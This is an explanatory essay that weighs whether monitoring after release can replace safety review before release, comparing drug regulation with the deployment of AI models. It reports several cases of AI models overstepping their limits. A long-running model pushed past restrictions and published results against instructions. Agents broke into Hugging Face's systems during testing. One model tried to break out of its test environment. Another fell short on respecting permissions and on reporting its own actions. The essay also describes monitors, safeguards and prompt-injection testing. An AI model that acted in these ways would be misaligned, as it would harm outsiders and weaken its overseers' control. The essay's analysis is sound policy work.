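# Can monitoring after release replace safety review before it? Drugs and AI models compared

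## How drugs and AI models are checked before and after release

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms after its release. It usually accompanies a gate, a decision point before release at which a product must meet stated evidence requirements or stay off the market. A regulator reviews a new drug before anyone may sell it, and afterwards regulators, doctors and manufacturers watch for side effects, which is called pharmacovigilance. The arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI) models are less settled. Developers test their models before release, largely under their own rules, and monitor them afterwards, while governments are still working out how much testing and monitoring to require.

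Some AI developers defend iterative deployment, in which they release models in steps and use what they learn to correct them and prepare the next. They argue that real-world use reveals problems that no earlier test could find, so release is part of making a model safe. Critics answer that developers should show that a model is safe before the public gets it. Others think the right approach depends on whether a release can be undone. Drugs are a useful comparison because regulators have for decades both reviewed them before release and monitored them afterward, and both checks have sometimes failed.

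### How a drug reaches patients

Developers first test a drug in cell cultures and animals, which takes an estimated 2 to 6.5 years, according to the Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. In the United States, they then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national drug regulator, to start trials in people. A review team has 30 days to review the animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans, and it can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The FDA's *Step 3*, one of its guides for patients, gives typical figures for the trials that follow.

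| Phase | People | Length | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |
| IV (after approval) | Several thousand patients | No typical figure | Not applicable |

Phase I tests how much of the drug the body can tolerate. Researchers set doses using animal data and watch for acute side effects. The volunteers are often healthy, but trials of cancer drugs enroll patients with the cancer being treated. Phase II tests the drug in a few hundred people who have the disease. That is too few to show whether the drug helps them, but the results add safety data and help researchers design the larger phase III trial. Phase III tests whether the drug helps patients. It also produces most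 of the safety data, because a larger and longer trial is more likely to reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Multiplying the FDA's percentages for each phase shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering phase I reach phase IV.

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug between phases III and IV. The company files a New Drug Application, which must contain a proposed label and every study it has, from animal work onwards. Reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical results, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. If questions remain, the FDA may call a committee of outside experts. The review team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. The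 FDA can also ask for more studies, and the company then chooses whether to run them or give up.

The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5* that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that substantial uncertainty remains until a large and diverse population has used a drug over time. Some of the missing evidence comes from phase IV studies, which are done after approval because the regulator requires them or the maker has promised them. The rest comes from ordinary use. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers send the FDA reports of suspected side effects, and a programme called Sentinel searches health records and insurance claims.

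A report of this kind proves little by itself. People who have never taken a drug also have heart attacks, so analysts need to know how often this happens, known as the background rate, before they can tell whether the drug's users have more than expected. Unconfirmed evidence that a product may cause harm is called a signal. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which reports to a US database helped researchers discover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities responded with a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

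That vaccine had already been through large trials, as has almost any new drug that pharmacovigilance follows. By the time monitoring begins, testing and review before release have removed most of the candidates that were ineffective or plainly toxic. The record of drug regulation is therefore good evidence of what monitoring adds to review before release, but much weaker evidence of how monitoring would perform without it.

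### How an AI model reaches users

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, do not go through fixed phases. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of managing these models' risks. They found that there was no stable scientific consensus and that safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. The open problems include how much risk to accept and when to deploy. Large developers still follow a recognisable sequence, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a well-documented case.

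The sequence starts with evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The main worry with Astra was hacking. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested for this. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first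 model to reach the Critical level.

Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's published account of Astra's tests and safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

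OpenAI let its staff use Astra before the public could, and limited their access at first. Before any internal use, the model had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether it stays within its instructions and limits. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in automated attacks on AI systems, also worked with OpenAI to test whether malicious instructions planted in outside material could hijack the model.

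Governments may also get early access to models, but in the United States this is voluntary. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had also asked US developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute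 new models before release, but had dropped that request by October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to allow release under its framework. This was a pre-release check, since a stated standard delayed the model, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it. The company had earlier paused some training for two weeks because its agents, while taking a hacking evaluation, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that AI models can harm outsiders during testing, before a check at the point of release could prevent it.

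OpenAI used staged release for Astra's hacking abilities, widening access in steps that each depended on the results of the last. It planned to give them first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on cyber defence. For everyone else, automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In the ChatGPT app, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in software that other companies have built on the model, the task ends. Pharmacovigilance has nothing this fast. A drug regulator learns of a harm after it has happened, often from a doctor who suspected the drug and took the trouble to report it.

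Correction can be quick too. Astra is a hosted model, meaning it runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can change it, switch it off or replace it with an earlier version (a rollback). OpenAI also uses what it learns from use in later tests. One set of evaluations in the system card contains difficult cases from real conversations, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well. This iterative deployment has a parallel in medicine. Weidinger and colleagues recount how reports of medical devices failing patients of some races led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials.

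### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who propose monitoring drugs or AI models after release may want it to replace review before release, may accept it in exchange for a less strict review, or may only want to add it to the existing review.

The United States has no current example of monitoring after release replacing safety review before it for new prescription drugs. The nearest case in AI is a 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and relies on incident reports and government checks of the companies' claims. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. However, the companies covered by the law can and do hold models back under their own rules, so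 California is not a test of monitoring alone.

Drug regulators sometimes accept less evidence before approval in exchange for more afterward. The clearest example is accelerated approval, in which the FDA approves a drug on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, and the maker must confirm the benefit later. A broader change came in February 2026. Since the 1960s the FDA had generally wanted two pivotal trials, the large trials on which an approval rests. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would now normally be enough. Both were senior FDA officials at the time, Makary as commissioner. The second trial had reduced the risk of approving a drug because of a chance result. A drug that does nothing will appear to work in a single trial about 250 times in 10,000, but in both of two independent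 trials only about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0006).

Prasad and Makary deny that they are relaxing the standard. They argue that a better understanding of biology now supplies some of the assurance that a second trial used to give, and that two badly designed trials are no safeguard. Single-trial approvals were also already common, so the change is smaller than it sounds. In 1995–1997, 81% of new drug approvals rested on at least two pivotal trials, as Schneider (2023) reported in *Experts: FDA has legal authority to require greater postmarket safeguards*, but by 2020 more than half of new medicines came to market with one, according to BioPharma Dive. The change amounts to an exchange of evidence before approval for monitoring afterward, because the officials introduced the lower requirement, which had a clear rule, together with an initiative to collect data on all drugs and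 devices after approval. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that this surveillance would be important but that the announcement gave no details of it.

It is hard to find a clear case of an AI developer accepting weaker evidence of safety before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Astra's staged release comes closest, since OpenAI gave a few testers abilities that it was not yet ready to offer more widely. But the company did not say that it had made such an exchange.

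Adding monitoring to prior review is the least controversial of the three. Citeline's *Postmarketing Safety* describes how the FDA screens reports on many new drugs every week for their first three years on the market. This screening does not make it easier for a drug to pass review. OpenAI likewise presents its monitoring of Astra as an extra layer and says that it cannot replace good alignment of the models. The company had also just introduced stricter tests for models to pass before internal use. An argument for adding monitoring does not support replacing review with it, but the two are easy to confuse when someone says only that real-world monitoring is essential.

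### What the dispute turns on

How far monitoring can replace review before release depends on several questions that evidence can help answer. The first is what tests can find before release. A drug trial has a few thousand patients, and an evaluation of an AI model covers only the situations its designers thought of. The second is what monitoring can find after release, since a harm must stand out from the background rate and a person or classifier must notice it. The third is whether anyone acts on a warning. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for years after a trial had indicated a risk of heart attacks. The fourth, when a product is approved early in exchange for later evidence, is whether its maker carries out the promised studies.

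Finally, people cannot always undo a release or the harm it caused. OpenAI can withdraw a model hosted on its own systems, but a developer that publishes open weights, a model's numerical parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, cannot recall the copies. Withdrawing a product also cannot repair irreversible harm, such as a patient's death from a side effect.

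## The case for learning from real-world use

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that developers should release models early and in small steps, while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI has developed this argument over several years, starting with a model it at first declined to release.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce large amounts of deceptive, biased or abusive text. It published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, so it withheld the model mainly to gain time. *On the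 Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists the intended uses of that time as testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

In May OpenAI published a version with about 350 million parameters, gave larger versions to selected partners, and began calling the process staged release. In August it published a version with 774 million parameters. It said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

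Researchers at one partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. However, when another partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat.

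GPT-2 is only a limited precedent for relying on monitoring. OpenAI published each version for anyone to download, so it could not have withdrawn a harmful one or seen what most people did with their copies. The protection came from holding back the larger versions, which made each stage a check before the next release. OpenAI found little misuse and released the full model as planned, so nobody knows whether evidence of more misuse would have stopped it.

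### From GPT-3 to a general strategy

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently. From June 2020, outside developers could build software on the model, but it stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could monitor its use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author was the policy researcher Miles Brundage, reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

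Some of OpenAI's original safeguards for GPT-3 turned out to address the wrong risk. The company had limited the length of the model's output because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. Its staff also found that academic tests often did not reflect the risks they saw in practice. They built new tests and classifiers, and used them to improve the training data for models.

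These lessons would have been hard to learn in a laboratory, because they concern how people choose to use a tool. But learning them after release allowed real misuse, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some cases for which it had no clear policy.

OpenAI turned this experience into a general strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy less powerful systems first, so that developers would not have just "one shot to get it right". It argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that a gradual transition would let people and institutions adapt while the stakes were relatively low. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it added that "there is a limit to what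 we can learn in a lab", because no amount of testing can predict every way people will use or abuse a model.

OpenAI also supported testing before release. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and it said that efforts like its own should undergo independent audits before releasing new systems. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it did not specify what evidence would show such a shift.

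### Continuous and discontinuous progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) explains the company's approach by contrasting two views of how AI develops. On the discontinuous view, AI goes abruptly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so developers get no practice with anything like the dangerous system before it arrives. They can only rehearse by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. On the continuous view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved to the continuous view, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

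OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the discontinuous approach. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of its caution had assumed AGI would arrive suddenly.

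OpenAI's 2019 statements mostly support him. The company justified its caution by naming possible misuses, such as fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. However, it adopted a staged release only three months after withholding the model, and MIT Technology Review described the change at the time as a revision of its stance.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If OpenAI's staff remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay a later model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued similarly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand what a full release would do. He also quoted a version of the passage in which OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The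 word is now "outsized", so the company seems to have softened it. Jack Clark, a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, has drawn a lesson closer to OpenAI's. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Clark's warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

### What the argument depends on

OpenAI's argument rests on five premises:

- AI progresses in small steps.
- Real-world use reveals problems that tests miss.
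- Early harms are small enough to correct.
- Lessons from one model carry over to the next.
- Society needs time to adapt.

Experience with one model is a good guide to the next only if the two are similar in ability and behaviour. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. Mowshowitz thought that several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, might already have differed this much. GPT-6 Astra may be a more recent example, since it was far better than its predecessor at turning newly disclosed software flaws into attacks.

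Even if progress is smooth on average, risk can rise suddenly. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may be harmless, while a slightly better one that completes all ten is dangerous. Trager's point does give developers a reason to release more often, because longer gaps between releases mean larger jumps in ability. But it also means the argument is weakest for the most concerning models, those with abilities that no earlier model had.

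**Use reveals what tests miss.** This premise has the most evidence behind it, including the experience with GPT-3. It requires that conditions in use differ from those in tests, which they nearly always do, and that somebody notice the failure. It does not establish how many people need access. A small group of early users limits the damage but may not use the model as the public would. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use, and suggests that a neutral third party choose the early users to cover a wider range.

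Learning from real-world use requires that early failures do limited damage and that the developer can stop them. Running the model on the developer's own computers helps, but only while the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

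The damage may also grow as models improve. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in October 2026, saying that "the time for trial and error is over", according to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale is growing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson did not deny that OpenAI learns from failures, but he objected to the harm they now cause. His objection is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 essay, which recommended learning from deployment while the stakes were relatively low and allowed that the balance could change.

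A fix for one model helps with the next only if the same causes are still present. OpenAI warns that what developers learn from older models, or from models trained in other ways, is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Lessons about the people who misuse models probably carry over better than lessons about how a model behaves. Spammers will still want to send spam when a new model comes out, so what OpenAI learned about them from GPT-3 should remain useful, whereas a change in training can alter a model's behaviour.

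**Time to adapt.** Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if the releases do not speed up development. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest and investment in language models. OpenAI's 2023 essay also lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. If each release brings the next one forward, people may get earlier warning but less time to act on it. The premise that release helps society adapt has no real counterpart in medicine, where regulators do not approve a drug so that the public can get used to it.

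### The pause of a long-running model in 2026

OpenAI's best evidence comes from limited, monitored use, inside the company, of a model that the public could not use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the results. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

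The model did things OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. In one internal evaluation, it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to report them only inside the company. OpenAI also found that actions that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, and its controls mostly checked one action at a time.

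OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks into the renewed use, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

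This is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss, since the model showed the behaviour in use after evaluations had failed to capture it. The most useful finding is that when OpenAI improved the model's results on the new evaluations, the model also behaved more safely in later use, which suggests the evaluations reflected how it behaves in practice. But OpenAI published no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after the changes. The replay also covered only situations in which OpenAI already knew of a problem, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

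The case also weakens the claim that lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI had years of experience with earlier models, but it had designed its evaluations for shorter tasks, and they did not prepare it for a model that would keep trying for hours.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account of the episode. He objected that most of the changes helped catch unwanted actions without removing the model's tendency to attempt them, and he doubted that forgotten instructions were the real cause. In his view, iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but patching one failure after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI changed the model's training as well as its surroundings, but has not shown that this removed the cause.

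Even this small trial had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had posted, but other people had already seen them, and it counted six later entries that drew on them to set records in a public programming contest. The effect was harmless, perhaps even useful, but if the material had been more sensitive, pausing the model would not have undone the effect either.

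All of this happened before any public release, so the trial was closer to a phase I drug trial than to pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs already on the market. It supports adding a period of limited use before a model goes on sale. It does not show that finding such problems requires public use, and it offers little support for removing safety review before release. Internal use may also become more important. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in 2026, expects companies to make more of their most consequential decisions before any public release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

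### Whether OpenAI wants monitoring to replace the gate

OpenAI says that monitoring after release cannot replace safety review before it. In its July 2026 account, it said that evaluations before deployment "remain essential" and that monitoring should accompany them. In its 2025 statement, it said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still assigned safeguards to each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in August that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot", according to a reporter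 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

Much of OpenAI's practice fits this position. The company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's launch to strengthen safeguards, and shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A company that relied only on monitoring after release would have had no reason to do either.

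Critics see OpenAI's approach differently. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan in 2025 that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully dealt with them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, called the approach an excuse for releasing models without making sure they were safe. Both spoke before the pauses and delays of 2026, which suggest that OpenAI does not simply release whatever it builds. Robinson's criticism is harder to dismiss because he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and knew the company's gates firsthand. He said that OpenAI relied heavily on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerged.

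Both descriptions could be accurate. A developer can test every model before release and still accept weaker evidence of safety because it expects to correct mistakes later. Monitoring would then have replaced part of the review, even though every model was still tested. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, particularly if the standard kept changing. When a senator asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment, Altman (2023) replied that OpenAI was "constantly refining" its process and described its current approach.

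OpenAI has not said that it lowers its requirements in this way, and it has sometimes tightened its tests, as it did before Astra's internal use, which suggests the opposite. Better evidence may come from the outside organisations that it began to admit in November 2026. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. They may be able to see whether staff who find a problem before release fix it then or leave it to monitoring afterwards.

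## The case for showing safety before release

People who want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it mostly accept that real-world use reveals problems. They object to learning about a harm from its victims when the developer could have looked for it first. US drug law rests on the same objection. Congress first required drugmakers to show that a drug was safe before selling it in 1938 and strengthened the requirement in 1962, both times after a medicine had harmed people who could not have known the danger.

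### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

In the early twentieth century, US drug law was mainly about labels. Harvey Wiley, a government chemist who tested food preservatives on volunteers, came to believe that manufacturers should have to show that their products were safe, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906, often called the Wiley Act, banned false labels but still let companies sell drugs that nobody had tested.

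In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors already used as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide, beginning in early September. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the deaths at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who suffered kidney failure and were in severe pain for one to three weeks.

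The response was fast and thorough. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the association then issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through thousands of sales records, and one inspector found a bottle that mourners had left on a patient's grave. The searchers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made, and the remaining six or so had caused all the deaths.

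Few recalls could do much better, and this one still came too late for the more than 100 people who died. It also depended on luck, because the FDA could seize the product only on the grounds that the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

Congress had been considering a new drug law for years, and the deaths hastened its passage. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to Wax, the law changed the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated adulterated drugs into an agency that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new drugs.

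The case is better evidence for a modest safety review before release than for a demanding one, and it does not show that a drug needs years of trials. A few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, and so would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it during pregnancy, and it caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, as *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* recounts. The German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the defects.

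Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States in those years. Under the 1938 law the FDA had only 60 days to object to a new drug, but Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing thalidomide, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Even so, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that draws on this history, puts the number of abnormal births from the drug in the United States at 17. Some of the mothers had taken samples that the company had distributed to doctors for loosely supervised trials.

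Kelsey thought the evidence of thalidomide's safety was thin, and she became more worried when a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects. If the law had required her to prove that it was dangerous, she would probably have had to let it through. The best historical argument for placing the burden of proof on the maker is that it allowed her to stop a harm she had not identified.

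But the evidence that proved Frances Kelsey right came from countries where thalidomide was already on sale. American patients benefited both from safety review before release at home and from what was learned from patients harmed abroad. If every country had waited, researchers would have found the birth defects before release only by testing the drug's effects in pregnancy, which was not routine at the time.

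Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. The FDA now had 180 days to reach a decision, and a drug could no longer go on sale because the agency had not objected in time. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that it worked. They also had to get consent from people in trials and report side effects after approval. The effectiveness requirement let reviewers ask whether a drug's benefits justified its risks, but it did not address the fault in thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

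The disaster led governments to improve monitoring as well as review, rather than treat the two as alternatives. Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018), in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, treat the disaster as a turning point for the field. In 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects.

Neither US law required certainty. In practice, drugmakers must run agreed kinds of tests, submit the results, and persuade reviewers that the benefits outweigh the known risks.

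### Who should have to prove what about AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for a similar rule on a podcast in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a company must convince the FDA before selling a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and costs around a billion dollars. He thought AI should face at least that requirement. He guessed that the situation would become much worse within a year or two, since people were already using AI to improve AI. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he does not want to halt development because he considers AI too valuable in science, medicine and education.

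The comparison with drugs settles who should produce the evidence, but it helps less in deciding what that evidence should be, because no AI evaluation is as widely accepted as a phase III trial.

*A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* makes a fuller argument about the burden of proof. It is one of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The OpenAI document, a 2025 defence of iterative deployment, treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to deploy systems and learn from them. The essay argues instead that if a system has a decent chance of causing extinction, its developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. In the meantime, it says, they can reason from existing evidence, and "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway".

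The author also disagrees with OpenAI that continuous progress is reassuring. Progress can be predictable and still move too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. OpenAI itself expects that AI will begin transforming the world within a few years, and that the resulting world will differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s.

To show how companies can exploit uncertainty, the essay quotes a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1997 one in which Mobil said science did not yet have the answers on global warming. Comparing OpenAI to these companies is harsh, because it openly discusses the dangers of its products, but the examples point to an advantage of requiring proof of safety before release. A developer that loses sales while safety is in doubt has a reason to resolve the doubt, whereas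 a product already on the market earns money for as long as the doubt lasts.

The essay's central complaint is that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. The company hopes to use increasingly capable AI to help control later systems, and admits that this is "not yet proven". Nobody knows how capable a system must be to solve the control problem or to cause a catastrophe, so developers might reach the dangerous level first. The author argues that a company which says it might cause extinction must show that it will not, rather than leave critics to prove that it will.

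A drugmaker can follow an expensive but familiar procedure to show that a drug is safe, but nobody knows how to show that a superintelligent system would be safe. For now, requiring developers to do so amounts to a ban. The author would probably accept this, since the essay calls on companies to stop racing to build such systems at all. A safety review before release would come too late to prevent the danger of building them.

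For current models, developers can meet narrower demands. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become better at sustained, difficult work but had shortcomings in respecting permissions and reporting its own actions, according to IT之家. A developer can therefore hold back a model over shortcomings in a specific kind of behaviour without first settling whether AI in general is safe.

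### A scheme for approving AI models

*Certified Safe* sets out in more detail what developers would have to show. Its scheme covers models whose training would use more than a large, fixed amount of computing power. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will progress, and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, the developer and the regulator draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to test the model against each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.

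A model that meets every requirement receives a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may release it and the safety measures that must continue after release. Monitoring therefore adds to the review before release and does not make up for a failed test. Under the scheme, the developer also commits to its tests before it knows how the finished model will perform. Otherwise, a company under pressure to launch could dismiss a disappointing result as unimportant.

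The proposal borrows this structure from aircraft certification, and cites the very small number of deaths on US airlines since 2010 as a sign that certification works. But even demanding certification can fail, so monitoring is still needed after release. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and aviation authorities grounded it only after crashes in 2018 and 2019 had killed 346 people.

The most urgent recommendations in *Certified Safe* include better evaluations and a clear account of what makes a model ready for release, so the main tests its approval scheme needed did not yet exist in 2024. The paper also warns that a developer might use an unapproved model internally, which is one reason its scheme starts before training.

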